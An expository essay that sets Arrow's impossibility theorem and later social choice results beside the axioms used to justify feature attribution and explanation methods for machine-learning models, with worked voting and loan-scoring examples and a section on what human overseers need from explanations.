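# Impossibility theorems in social choice and the axioms of interpretability methods

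## What axioms do for voting rules and for explanations of AI models

To choose between procedures using the axiomatic method, a theorist states exactly what properties a good procedure should have, then works out which procedures have them. The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the method to the study of voting in 1950. Earlier writers, from Condorcet in the eighteenth century onward, had examined particular voting procedures one at a time. Arrow started from the properties instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) recounts. Much of social choice theory, the part of economics that deals with collective decisions, has worked that way since.

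Computer scientists now use axioms in the same way to defend methods of explaining artificial intelligence. In the field of interpretability, they study why a machine-learning model gives a particular output. A model learns its behaviour by training on data, and its developers often cannot work out the reasons for a decision by inspecting the many numbers inside it.

### What a voting rule takes in and puts out

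A voting rule takes one ballot from each voter and returns a collective decision. In the model from Endriss and Schmidtlein's *What's in an axiom?* (2025), each ballot ranks all the candidates, and the output is one winner or several tied winners. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, wanted the output to be a ranking of all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. He used the term "social welfare function" for a rule that turns every admissible list of individual rankings into one such social ranking. The admissible lists are the rule's domain.

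Take three voters who must rank disarmament, cold war and hot war, the policies that Arrow suggested.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disarmament | cold war | hot war |
| 2 | cold war | hot war | disarmament |
| 3 | hot war | disarmament | cold war |

A natural rule compares the policies two at a time and ranks one above the other if most voters do. Voters 1 and 3 put disarmament above cold war, voters 1 and 2 put cold war above hot war, and voters 2 and 3 put hot war above disarmament. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, which is not a ranking, so pairwise majority voting is not a social welfare function on any domain that includes these ballots. Another rule gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. On these ballots every policy gets six points, and the result is a three-way tie, which is unhelpful but still counts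 as a ranking. Arrow objected to the points rule because the withdrawal of a losing candidate can turn the winner's lead into a tie.

### What a feature attribution takes in and puts out

A feature attribution method takes a trained model, one input and a point of comparison, and gives each feature of the input a number that represents its contribution to the model's output. The features are pixels if the model labels photographs, and facts about an applicant if it scores loans. Two well-known methods are SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), and integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

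Suppose a bank's model scores applicants on two features: annual income in thousands of euros, and debt as a percentage of income. The score is twice the income minus the debt ratio, so an applicant with an income of 50 and a ratio of 40 gets 2 × 50 − 40 = 60 points. Lundberg and Lee give a formula for models like this, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add the results. The formula treats the features as independent. A feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the average applicant earns 40 and has a ratio of 30, income gets 2 × (50 − 40) = +20 and debt gets −1 × (40 − 30) = −10.

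The average applicant is the baseline here, the reference input that the method compares against. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution needs a baseline because when people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare it with a case where the cause is absent. For an object-recognition model, they use a black image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices: a row of zeros, the population mean, inputs drawn from the training data, and a blurred copy of the picture.

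The choice can reverse an explanation. Say the bank compares the same applicant with a typical successful one, who earns 60 and has a debt ratio of 20.

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Income | Debt ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average applicant | 50 | +20 | −10 | +10 |
| typical successful applicant | 100 | −20 | −20 | −40 |

Income now counts against the applicant instead of in their favour, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both answers are correct, because this person earns more than most applicants but less than most successful ones.

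In each row the attributions add up to the applicant's score, 60, minus the score at the baseline. That property is completeness. For a model F, an input x, a baseline x′ and attributions a₁ to aₙ:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

When the baseline is a distribution of inputs, the model's average output over that distribution replaces F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as an insurer does when setting premiums from credit data.

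Linearity concerns models that someone has built by adding other models together. Write A(F) for the list of attributions that a method gives for model F, with the input and the baseline held fixed. Then for any models F and G and any weights b and c:

A(bF + cG) = b·A(F) + c·A(G)

If the bank adds a second model that takes off three more points for each percentage point of debt, the second model's attributions, measured against the average applicant, are 0 for income and −30 for debt. The combined model's attributions are +20 and −40, the sums of the two models' attributions for each feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) requires only a weaker form of linearity, limited to models without interactions, where the effect of one feature does not depend on the value of another.

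### Words that change their meaning

None of these names is standard. Lundberg and Lee call completeness "local accuracy", and game theorists call it "efficiency". In voting theory, a rule is Pareto efficient, as Endriss and Schmidtlein define it, if it never elects a candidate when all the voters prefer the same other candidate. "Completeness" also has other meanings. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, use it for methods that leave out no valid explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use it for rankings that put every feature above or below every other.

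"Consistency" is even more confusing. For Lundberg and Lee, it means that a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. In voting, Condorcet consistency means that a candidate who would beat each rival one to one must win. Logicians call a set of requirements consistent if they do not contradict one another. From here on, "consistency" has the logician's sense, "completeness" means only that attributions add up to the difference from the baseline, and a ranking without ties is called a "total ranking".

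### What a list of axioms can lead to

In both fields, an axiom is a precise property that someone has argued a rule or method should have. Endriss and Schmidtlein describe an axiom in social choice as "obviously desirable", whereas one in mathematical logic is "obviously true". An impossibility result is a proof that no rule or method satisfies every axiom on a given list, and Arrow's theorem is a famous example. A characterisation result is a proof that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies them all.

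Amgoud and colleagues obtained all of these outcomes from a single list of ten axioms. They studied explanations that draw on a sample of cases and give reasons instead of numbers, such as "the bank refused the loan because of a past default". A small invented sample is enough to show how a contradiction arises.

| Applicant | Income | Credit history | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | none | approved |
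| 2 | low | clean | approved |
| 3 | low | past default | refused |
| 4 | low | none | refused |

Four demands seem reasonable. Every applicant should get a reason, and it should consist of facts about that applicant. It should contain nothing unnecessary, judging by the sample. Finally, no person should fit both a reason for approval and a reason for refusal.

Applicant 1 can then have only one reason, "high income", because the absence of a credit history also fits applicant 4, whom the bank refused. Applicant 3 can have only "past default", because a low income also fits applicant 2, whom the bank approved. If someone applies with a high income and a past default, both reasons fit, and they support opposite decisions. Amgoud and colleagues prove in general that no method meets all four of these demands.

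If reasons may include superfluous facts, some methods satisfy the other three axioms. The paper also shows that a whole family of methods satisfies two basic axioms: a reason consists of the applicant's own data, and everyone in the sample who fits it got the same decision as the applicant. Only one method in that family gives every reason that meets both axioms.

Another possibility, besides contradiction and characterisation, is that methods satisfy the axioms but their output fails to answer the user's question. Bilodeau and colleagues proved such an uninformativeness result for moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. For these classes, any complete and linear attribution method, such as SHAP or integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing when a user tries to infer how the model behaves.

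The attributions for the bank's model are complete and linear, as are those of SHAP and integrated gradients in general, but a user may learn little from them. Other researchers have mistaken the theorem for an impossibility result. Caraker and colleagues wrongly write that it shows completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", and Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe it as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable demands.

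An example that Sundararajan and colleagues used for a different purpose shows the gap. A model has one input, and its output rises with that input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 between the two, so completeness requires an attribution of 1. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in the input, is 0 at 2. Sundararajan and colleagues counted this zero as a defect of gradient attribution, because the input caused the entire change in output but received no credit.

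But if the input is income, an applicant who asks whether a slightly higher salary would raise her score needs the attribution of zero. The attribution of 1 accounts for the difference between her score and that of someone with no income. Bilodeau and colleagues argue more generally that the wish to understand a model "is not well defined without a concrete downstream task".

### Axioms as value judgments

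Mathematics does not settle which properties belong on a list of axioms. Arrow wrote that his conditions "are of course value judgments and could be called into question". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the word "axiom" can mislead here, because nobody presents the conditions as truths beyond doubt.

The same is true of explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues describe axioms as "desirable characteristics", and they discuss a model on which two complete methods disagree. The model outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, each with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while a method from the game theory of cost-sharing gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey conclude that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to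 keep.

Arrow's conditions exclude the idea of a social good that exists apart from what individuals want, so his framework has no independent fact that a social ranking could get wrong. An explanation of an AI model, however, can be checked against the model's behaviour. For example, a bank can raise the income on an application, run the model again and compare the scores. So even if an axiom for explanations appeals to everyone and some methods satisfy it, those methods may still leave people mistaken about the model.

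### What an overseer needs

Such mistakes matter most in oversight, where people or tools outside a model check whether it behaves and reasons acceptably. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes human oversight as monitoring a running system for failures, unsafe behaviour or biased outcomes, and intervening in what it does. Several people may share this work. In a hiring example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a manager judges for each applicant whether the system is fit to use, a technician monitors its performance across whole groups, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

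Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's version current to July 2026, will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The Act also provides that overseers should be able to interpret a system's output correctly, using the interpretation tools available. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk, and the trade federation Leaseurope gives 2 December 2027 as the final date from which the rules apply to them.

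Someone who oversees the bank's model will have fairly plain questions, such as whether it uses a legally forbidden feature like ethnicity, or whether a higher income would improve this applicant's chances. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to know whether an image classifier's predictions rely on a watermark.

Sundararajan and colleagues list the sensible axiom that a feature the model ignores must get an attribution of zero. To rule out the use of a forbidden feature, an overseer needs the converse, that the model ignores any feature that gets zero, which does not follow. An applicant whose debt ratio is exactly the average, 30, gets zero for debt, although the model takes off a point for every percentage point of it. If ethnicity replaced debt in the model, that applicant's explanation would not reveal its use. In so simple a model, the attributions for other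 applicants would reveal it, but an overseer cannot assume the same of a neural network.

Economists have responded to Arrow's theorem by weakening one of his conditions, restricting the preferences that a rule must handle, or letting voters grade the candidates instead of ranking them. These remedies are meant for contradictory axioms. Some lists of explanation axioms are contradictory, as the four loan applicants show, and the same kind of remedy works for them. If reasons may include superfluous facts, every applicant can have a reason that fits with all the others. When the axioms are consistent but the explanations are uninformative, giving up an axiom helps an overseer only if doing so allows a method that reveals more about the model.

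## 1950 to 1963: Arrow's theorem and why it holds

Arrow started from a puzzle that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The ballots on disarmament, cold war and hot war are an example. With the options labelled A, B and C, the three voters rank them ABC, BCA and CAB. Majority voting on pairs then produces a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each voter has a favourite, but whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it.

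A committee that votes on its options two at a time may not notice the cycle. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. Arrow saw the pattern in the US Congress, in the choice between no federal aid for schools, aid for public schools only, and aid for both public and church schools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1963 he defended his demand for a social ranking on the grounds that it keeps the outcome from depending on the path the group takes to it.

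### The five conditions

Arrow wanted to know whether any other rule could do better. His theorem concerns a fixed set of at least three options and a fixed, finite group of two or more people. Each person's ballot ranks all the options, with ties allowed. A profile is a list of ballots, one from each person, and a rule f gives for each profile P a social comparison f(P) of every pair of options. In the form that has become standard, the conditions on f are these:

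- Unrestricted domain: f(P) exists for every possible profile P.
- Social ordering: f(P) is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. So if x is at least as high as y in f(P), and y at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z.
- Weak Pareto: if every person in P strictly prefers x to y, then x is above y in f(P).
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person d such that, for every profile P and all options x and y, x is above y in f(P) whenever d strictly prefers x to y.
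- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: for any options x and y and any profiles P and Q, if each person ranks x and y the same way in P as in Q, then x and y stand in the same order in f(P) as in f(Q).

Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five. With only two options there is no difficulty, because majority voting satisfies them.

Arrow's 1950 conditions had two requirements in place of weak Pareto: an option could never lose ground because someone ranked it higher, and no social preference could be fixed in advance, regardless of the ballots. He derived weak Pareto from these requirements and independence. The rule must rank x above y for some profile of ballots, since otherwise it would exclude that result in advance. Moving x to the top of every ballot in that profile cannot lower it, so x still ranks above y. Everyone now prefers x to y, and by independence the rule must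 rank x above y in every other profile where everyone has that preference. Arrow restated his conditions in the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1963). He wrote that nobody could dispute the Pareto requirement except on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".

Arrow's set-up also restricts ballots to rankings only, so a rule cannot distinguish a voter who slightly prefers A to B from one who dreads B. Arrow left out the strength of preferences deliberately, because he held that comparing one person's utility with another's "has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this view to the neoclassical economics of his time.

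### How one voter ends up deciding everything

The usual proof assumes that a rule satisfies all the conditions other than non-dictatorship, and shows that it must have a dictator. The version here follows the economist Amartya Sen's argument, as reproduced in Goldman's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (1998). It relies on the concept of a decisive group. A group is decisive for x over y if the rule ranks x above y whenever all the group's members prefer x to y, whatever anyone else prefers. A group that is decisive for every pair of options is simply called decisive.

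Suppose that in one case everyone in a group G prefers A to B, everyone outside G prefers B to A, and the social ranking places A above B. By independence, the social ranking must place A above B whenever opinion on that pair divides this way, because nothing else on the ballots can affect the comparison. The next step of the proof introduces a third option, C.

| | Ballot |
|---|---|
| Members of G | A, then B, then C |
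| Everyone else | B first, then A and C in any order |

Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule gives a result for these ballots. The result ranks A above B because G prevails on that pair, and B above C by weak Pareto because everybody prefers B to C. By social ordering, it must then rank A above C. The people outside G could rank A and C in any order, and by independence the position of B on the ballots doesn't affect how A and C compare. So G, which had won only on A over B, is also decisive for A over C, meaning that A ranks above C whenever the members of G prefer it, whatever the others want.

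A similar argument replaces the other option. Let the members of G rank C, A, B, and let everyone else put both B and C above A. Then C is above A by weak Pareto, A is above B because G prevails, and C is above B by social ordering. Replacing one option at a time extends G's power from A over B to A over C, then to B over C, then to B over A, and in the same way to every other pair. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, calls this result the contagion lemma. For example, if a bloc of voters once gets disarmament ranked above cold war when everyone else prefers cold war, it must also prevail on any pair that includes hot war.

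The next step is to shrink a decisive group G that has at least two members. We divide G into two smaller groups, G₁ and G₂, and give the voters Condorcet's ballots.

| | Ballot |
|---|---|
| G₁ | A, B, C |
| G₂ | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

All the members of G prefer B to C, so B ranks above C in the social ordering. If A ranks above C, then G₁ has prevailed over everyone else, because it alone prefers A to C, and by contagion G₁ is decisive. Otherwise, C ranks at least as high as A, so B, which is above C, must also be above A. Then G₂ has prevailed, because it alone prefers B to A, and by contagion G₂ is decisive. Either way, a decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group.

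Weak Pareto makes the whole electorate decisive. When a decisive group is divided in two, one of the parts is also decisive, and that part can be divided again. Since the electorate is finite, the process ends with one decisive person, after at most four divisions in a committee of five. That person's strict preference settles every comparison, whatever anyone else wants, which violates non-dictatorship.

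Arrow gave a shorter argument in 1950 for two people and three options. If one person prevailed over the other on any pair, a chain of steps like those above would make that person a dictator. So whenever the two people disagree about a pair, the result must be a tie. Let one rank the options x, y, z and the other z, x, y. Both people prefer x to y, so x is above y in the result. They disagree about y and z, so y and z tie, which puts x above z. But they also disagree about x and z, so x and z must tie, which is a contradiction.

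In a recent proof, *Dictatorial profiles*, Bonifacio (2026) considers rankings without ties and does not use decisive groups. He calls a profile dictatorial if the social ranking matches some person's ballot and nobody with a different ballot can change the social ranking by changing only their own ballot. If every profile is dictatorial, the rule has a dictator. If some profile is not, independence allows the ballots to be rearranged, without changing the social ranking, until everyone agrees on a comparison that the social ranking reverses, which violates weak Pareto.

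Bonifacio also points out that his proof needs finitely many people and a third option to place between two others. Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that with infinitely many people, a rule can satisfy the other conditions without a dictator. The proof by decisive groups can fail in that case because repeatedly dividing an infinite group might never reach a single person.

When ballots and social rankings have no ties, the rules that satisfy weak Pareto and independence on the full domain are exactly the dictatorships. This makes Arrow's theorem a characterisation result as well, so Grossi compares it with the theorems that characterise majority voting for two options. It is an impossibility result only because non-dictatorship is also one of the axioms.

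### Dropping one condition at a time

Every condition is necessary for the theorem. If any one of them goes, some rule satisfies the other four.

| Condition dropped | A rule that satisfies the rest |
|---|---|
| Non-dictatorship | Copy the ballot of one chosen person |
| Weak Pareto | Return the same fixed ranking for every profile |
| Social ordering | Majority voting on each pair |
| Independence | Points for each place on a ballot, as in Borda's rule |
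| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting on each pair, with a domain that excludes cycles |

The fixed ranking has no dictator, because no one's ballot affects it. Arrow called this the "Platonic" case, after philosophers who believed in a social good that does not depend on what anyone wants.

Without social ordering, rules other than majority voting also produce cycles. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that any rule satisfying the other four conditions produces a cycle for some profile, and that for some profile the cycle includes every option. No option then comes first, second or last, whereas a cycle among three options out of ten could still leave a fourth that beats all the others.

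The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why the theorem needs unrestricted domain with a committee of three in which two members always submit the same ballot, though not always the same two. Majority voting then returns their shared ballot, so it never produces a cycle. No member is a dictator as long as each is sometimes outvoted by the other two. Majority voting also works for an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences, which arise when the options lie along a line and voters like an option less the further it is from their favourite.

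Arrow's definition of a dictator has an odd consequence in the same committee. Suppose one member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. He is always one of the two who agree, so the result always matches his preferences, and by the definition he is a dictator, although he only follows others. The definition requires only that the result agree with a person's preferences, which can happen without that person having any power. On an unrestricted domain the name fits better, because the dictator's preferences then prevail even in the many profiles where everyone else has the opposite ones.

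### Independence compares different profiles

A critic can test weak Pareto and social ordering on one profile at a time. Independence is different, because it concerns how the results for two profiles relate to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Condorcet's profile with a second one:

| Voter | Condorcet's profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
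| 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A |

Only B has moved. Voter 1 still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A, so independence requires the social ranking of A and C to be the same both times. Majority voting puts C above A in each case. If a ballot gives three points to its first choice, two to its second and one to its third, A and C tie in Condorcet's profile, but C leads by six to five in the second profile. Neither result looks wrong by itself, but the points rule violates independence because the two results differ.

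Livson and Prokopenko help explain the theorem by showing that a rule satisfies independence exactly when it consists of separate functions, one for each pair of options, that each depend only on the voters' opinions on that pair. With three options and no ties, the questions "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" have eight possible combinations of answers. Six form rankings and two form cycles. Every voter's ballot is one of the six, but separate functions produce the three social answers, and none of them receives the information needed to avoid a cycle. Under a dictatorship, the answers always form a ranking because they all come from one ballot.

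The independence condition is useful in Arrow's proof, but his own argument for it was less convincing. Arrow wrote that if a candidate dies after the votes are in, the sensible course is to cross out that candidate's name on every ballot and work out the result from what remains. He made a similar objection to the points rule, which can turn a lead into a tie when a losing candidate withdraws. But both examples shorten the list of options while the voters' preferences stay the same, whereas independence holds the options fixed and varies the preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the example of the dead candidate does not seem to support the condition, and economists have argued since the 1970s about whether Arrow confused two conditions.

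In 1963 Arrow gave another reason for independence, that nobody can observe people's preferences among unavailable options. This would justify ignoring how voters in the 2000 American presidential election compared the candidates with Abraham Lincoln. But independence also forbids using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare George W. Bush with Al Gore, even though Nader was on the ballot.

Ian Little rejected any link between profiles. If people's tastes change, he wrote in 1952, there is "a new world and a new order", and he saw no reason why the new social ranking should resemble the old one in any particular respect. On this view a rule can treat each profile separately, and Arrow's proof does not work, because it repeatedly carries results from one profile to another. Gammie's *Theory Arrow* is a version of Sen's proof that a computer can check. Gammie found that the appeal to independence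 was the main complication in formalising the first part.

In the bank's loan model, linearity is a condition of the same type. It relates the attributions for a combined model to those for the models that went into it, but does not restrict the attributions for any single model taken alone. Someone who cares about only one model could therefore raise Little's objection to linearity.

### Choosing a rule before anyone has voted

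When three people rank three options, each person has 13 possible rankings, six without ties and seven with, so there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. Unrestricted domain requires a social comparison for every profile, including some that may never occur.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Arrow's reason for requiring an unrestricted domain as epistemic. The designers of a rule choose it before they know what people want. If they are unwilling to assume anything about those preferences, Arrow argued, the rule must be "defined for every logically possible set of individual orderings". The more they know in advance, the fewer profiles the rule has to cover. The set of options can stay fixed, and even a choice between two candidates can have an unrestricted domain.

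Someone who publishes an attribution method for models that other people will train is in much the same position as Arrow's designers. The bank is in a different position if it only wants to explain the one model it already has. But it may still want to know how the explanation would change if the model were slightly different. Economists have given similar reasons for considering preferences that nobody holds. Serge Kolm suggested in 1996 that such preferences matter when people have to justify their choice of rule.

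Some knowledge about preferences does not help. If the options are ways to divide a pie among people who care only about their own slice, the rule need not cover profiles in which someone wants less. Arrow therefore tested his theorem on selfish people. Two of them share ten units each of two goods, and there are three possible divisions:

| Division | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
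| 1 | 5 of the first good, 1 of the second | 5 of the first, 9 of the second |
| 2 | 4 of the first good, 2 of the second | 6 of the first, 8 of the second |
| 3 | 3 of the first good, 3 of the second | 7 of the first, 7 of the second |

Any move from one division to another gives each person more of one good and less of the other. Even if we know that both people are selfish, either person could still rank the three divisions in any order, so the proof still works. It needs only three options that people might rank in any order, however much the designers know about how people rank the others.

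The theorem does not apply when there is only one good to divide. Selfish people can then rank the divisions only by how much they get themselves, so there is only one profile to consider. Arrow showed that any social ranking that differs from every individual's ranking then satisfies all his 1950 conditions.

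## 1948 to 2025: how economists responded to the theorem

Arrow's theorem leaves open which condition to give up. Few economists have wanted to give up non-dictatorship, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this condition has attracted very little discussion. Most of the work has required less of the social ranking, let voters' opinions of other options affect how two options are compared, or allowed fewer profiles of preferences. Duncan Black published his work on restricted preferences in 1948, before the theorem appeared. Other economists kept versions of all five conditions but changed the ballots so that voters could report more than a ranking.

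### Relaxing the social ranking

In a social ordering, ties must be transitive, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. People's own judgments can violate this. In a long row of coffee cups, each with a few more grains of sugar than the one before, someone may be unable to taste the difference between neighboring cups yet easily distinguish the first from the last. A social preference is quasi-transitive if A is above C whenever A is above B and B is above C, whether or not its ties are transitive.

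The weaker requirement is enough for the purpose Arrow gave in 1963, that the outcome should not depend on the path the group takes to it. Charles Plott made this idea precise in 1973. A group might divide its options into smaller sets, choose from each, and then choose among the winners. Its choice is path independent if every division leads to the same result. Plott found that quasi-transitive preferences guarantee this.

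Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that a rule can satisfy the weaker requirement along with Arrow's other conditions. The rule ranks one option above another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other, and otherwise the two tie. On the ballots A, B, C and C, A, B, from which Arrow derived his two-person contradiction in 1950, both people prefer A to B, so A ranks above B. They disagree about how C compares with A and B, so C ties with both. Arrow got his contradiction by assuming that ties are transitive, and without that assumption this outcome is allowed. But one dissenter in a country of millions is enough to turn any comparison into a tie, and Sen doubted that people would find the rule attractive.

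Allan Gibbard proved soon afterwards that the other rules of this kind are little better. His paper, *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014), remained unpublished for 45 years. In it he calls such rules "liberum veto" oligarchies, after the right of any single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block a decision. Under these rules, a group of oligarchs gets its way whenever all its members agree. If they disagree about two options, the options tie. Everyone is an oligarch under Sen's rule, and a dictatorship is an oligarchy with only one member.

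The veto comes from the same ballots that produce a dictator in Arrow's proof. That proof takes a decisive group, which is one that prevails whenever its members agree, and keeps dividing it until one person is left. When ties need not be transitive, the division can stop earlier. Suppose it stops at a group G of two or more people that contains no smaller decisive group, and let Ida be a member of G.

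| | Ballot |
|---|---|
| Ida | A, B, C |
| The rest of G | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

All of G prefers B to C, so B is above C. If C were above A, then B would also be above A, although only the rest of G prefers B to A. The rest of G would then be decisive, which contradicts the choice of G. So C cannot be above A, even though Ida is the only person who prefers A to C. She therefore has a veto on this pair, and it extends to the other pairs much as decisive power does in Arrow's proof.

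A group that only has to make choices could give up more. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces the impossibility mainly to the combination of two requirements. Choices must not depend on preferences about unavailable options, and a single social preference must determine every choice, whatever is available. He calls the second requirement fixity. Without it, a group can count points separately for each set of available options. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, give an example with seven voters.

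| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | X, Y, Z |
| 2 | Z, X, Y |
| 3 | Y, Z, X |

Under Borda's points rule, Y wins with 15 points to Z's 14 and X's 13. When only X and Y are available, X wins by four votes to three. Each choice depends only on how the voters rank the available options, which is what Arrow's original version of independence required. But the group's choice changes from Y to X when Z is removed.

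Kretz and Puppe studied what a group gains by tolerating such reversals. In their model, each person states which options are acceptable on every possible menu, and so does the group. Whether the group accepts an option on a menu may depend only on who accepts that option on that menu. The possible rules depend on which further conditions everybody's choices must meet. A contraction condition requires an acceptable option to stay acceptable when the menu shrinks. An expansion condition requires an option that is acceptable on each of two menus to be acceptable on the combined menu. If both conditions apply, and extra support never harms an option, the only possible rules are dictatorships. With four or more options, the expansion condition alone produces a dictator on every menu except the full one. If choices must instead be path independent, oligarchies become possible.

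Without the expansion condition, a group can use a quota rule, accepting an option if enough members accept it. Suppose nine people face three options. Each person must accept at least one, so some option has at least three supporters. A quota of three therefore always yields a choice, but a quota of four might not. The quota for pairs cannot be higher than three either, because the group could then accept an option when all three are available but reject it when only two are, which violates the contraction condition. But with a quota of three, a group that splits five to four over a pair accepts both options and so fails to choose between them. Kretz and Puppe's independence condition is stricter than Arrow's. They find that a somewhat looser one also permits approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins.

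### Letting other options count

Borda's rule gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking. With four candidates, first place earns four points, second place three, third place two and fourth place one. The rule always produces a social ranking, but it violates independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, in an example with three voters, how one of them can exploit this violation.

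| Ballots | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, BACD, BACD | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| ACDB, BACD, BACD | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Each voter ranks A and B in the same order in both rows, but B leads in the first row and A in the second. If the first row contains the voters' true opinions, voter 1 can get her favourite, A, elected by pretending that B is the worst candidate. The trick may fail if the other two voters expect it and put A last. Borda reportedly replied that he intended his scheme for honest people. Ramon Lull proposed the method in the thirteenth century, and Nicholas of Cusa recommended it in the fifteenth for electing Holy Roman Emperors. Both wanted voters to swear an oath of honesty first.

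The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence because without it rules are open to "gross manipulability". But Borda's rule is not the only one that voters can manipulate. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule always elects a single winner, and any of three or more candidates could win, then either it is a dictatorship or some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

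In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) accepts a different argument for independence, which is that it prevents a losing candidate from spoiling the election for a similar one. His example is based on the 2016 Republican primaries.

| Share of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

If the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, Trump is elected, although 60% of the voters prefer Kasich to him. If the middle group moved Rubio to the bottom of their ranking, Kasich would win. Independence rules out such a reversal, because no voter has changed how they rank Kasich against Trump.

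But independence also excludes information that has nothing to do with spoilers. Suppose 45 voters rank the candidates X, Z, Y and 55 rank them Y, X, Z. Under Borda's rule, X wins with 245 points, ahead of Y with 210 and Z with 145. If the 45 voters move Z to the bottom, Y beats X by 255 to 245. No voter ranks Z first in either case, so Z takes no first places from Y. Z's position can indicate how strongly voters feel about X and Y, since a voter who places Z between them probably sees a larger gap between them than a voter who places Z below both. Maskin proves that this is true on average for an observer with no prior information that distinguishes the candidates.

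He therefore proposes a weaker condition. The social ranking of two options may depend only on how each voter orders them and how many other options the voter places between them. This condition still stops Rubio from spoiling the election. The middle group places nobody between Kasich and Trump, whether Rubio is at the top or the bottom, so the social ranking of those two must stay the same.

Maskin showed that Borda's rule is the only voting rule that satisfies this condition, unrestricted domain and several undemanding axioms. A rule must treat all voters equally and all options equally, and extra support for one of two tied options must break the tie. If separate groups arrive at the same ranking without ties, the top option must also win when the groups vote together. Very small changes in the shares of voters must not make the result jump.

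So a weaker independence condition turns Arrow's impossibility result into a characterisation result. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) explains why the two types of result are so close. He compares singling out one rule to brinkmanship, because a theorist has to keep adding axioms until only one rule is left, then stop before adding another that would eliminate it too.

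Maskin's theorem assumes a continuum of voters, so only their shares matter, and it does not allow ties on ballots. Maskin leaves open how far it extends to a finite number of voters. The less familiar axioms are also necessary. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines other rules that satisfy the modified independence condition. Maskin reports that one of Gendler's rules for three options violates only the axiom about groups that vote together. The modified condition also does not prevent manipulation. When voter 1 moved B from second place to last, she put two candidates between A and B instead of none. Under Borda's rule, that false ballot has the same effect as a sincere strong preference.

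Mark Fleurbaey gave fairness as another reason for looking beyond the pair. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and someone proposes taking an apple and an orange from Bob and giving them to Ann. Ann will always be in favour and Bob against. A division is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket, so checking it for envy requires comparing it with a division outside the pair, in which they swap baskets. Depending on their tastes, the present division may be free of envy while the new one is not, or the other way round. A rule that favours divisions without envy must therefore sometimes reject the transfer and sometimes accept it, which independence forbids because Ann's and Bob's opinions on that pair of divisions are the same each time.

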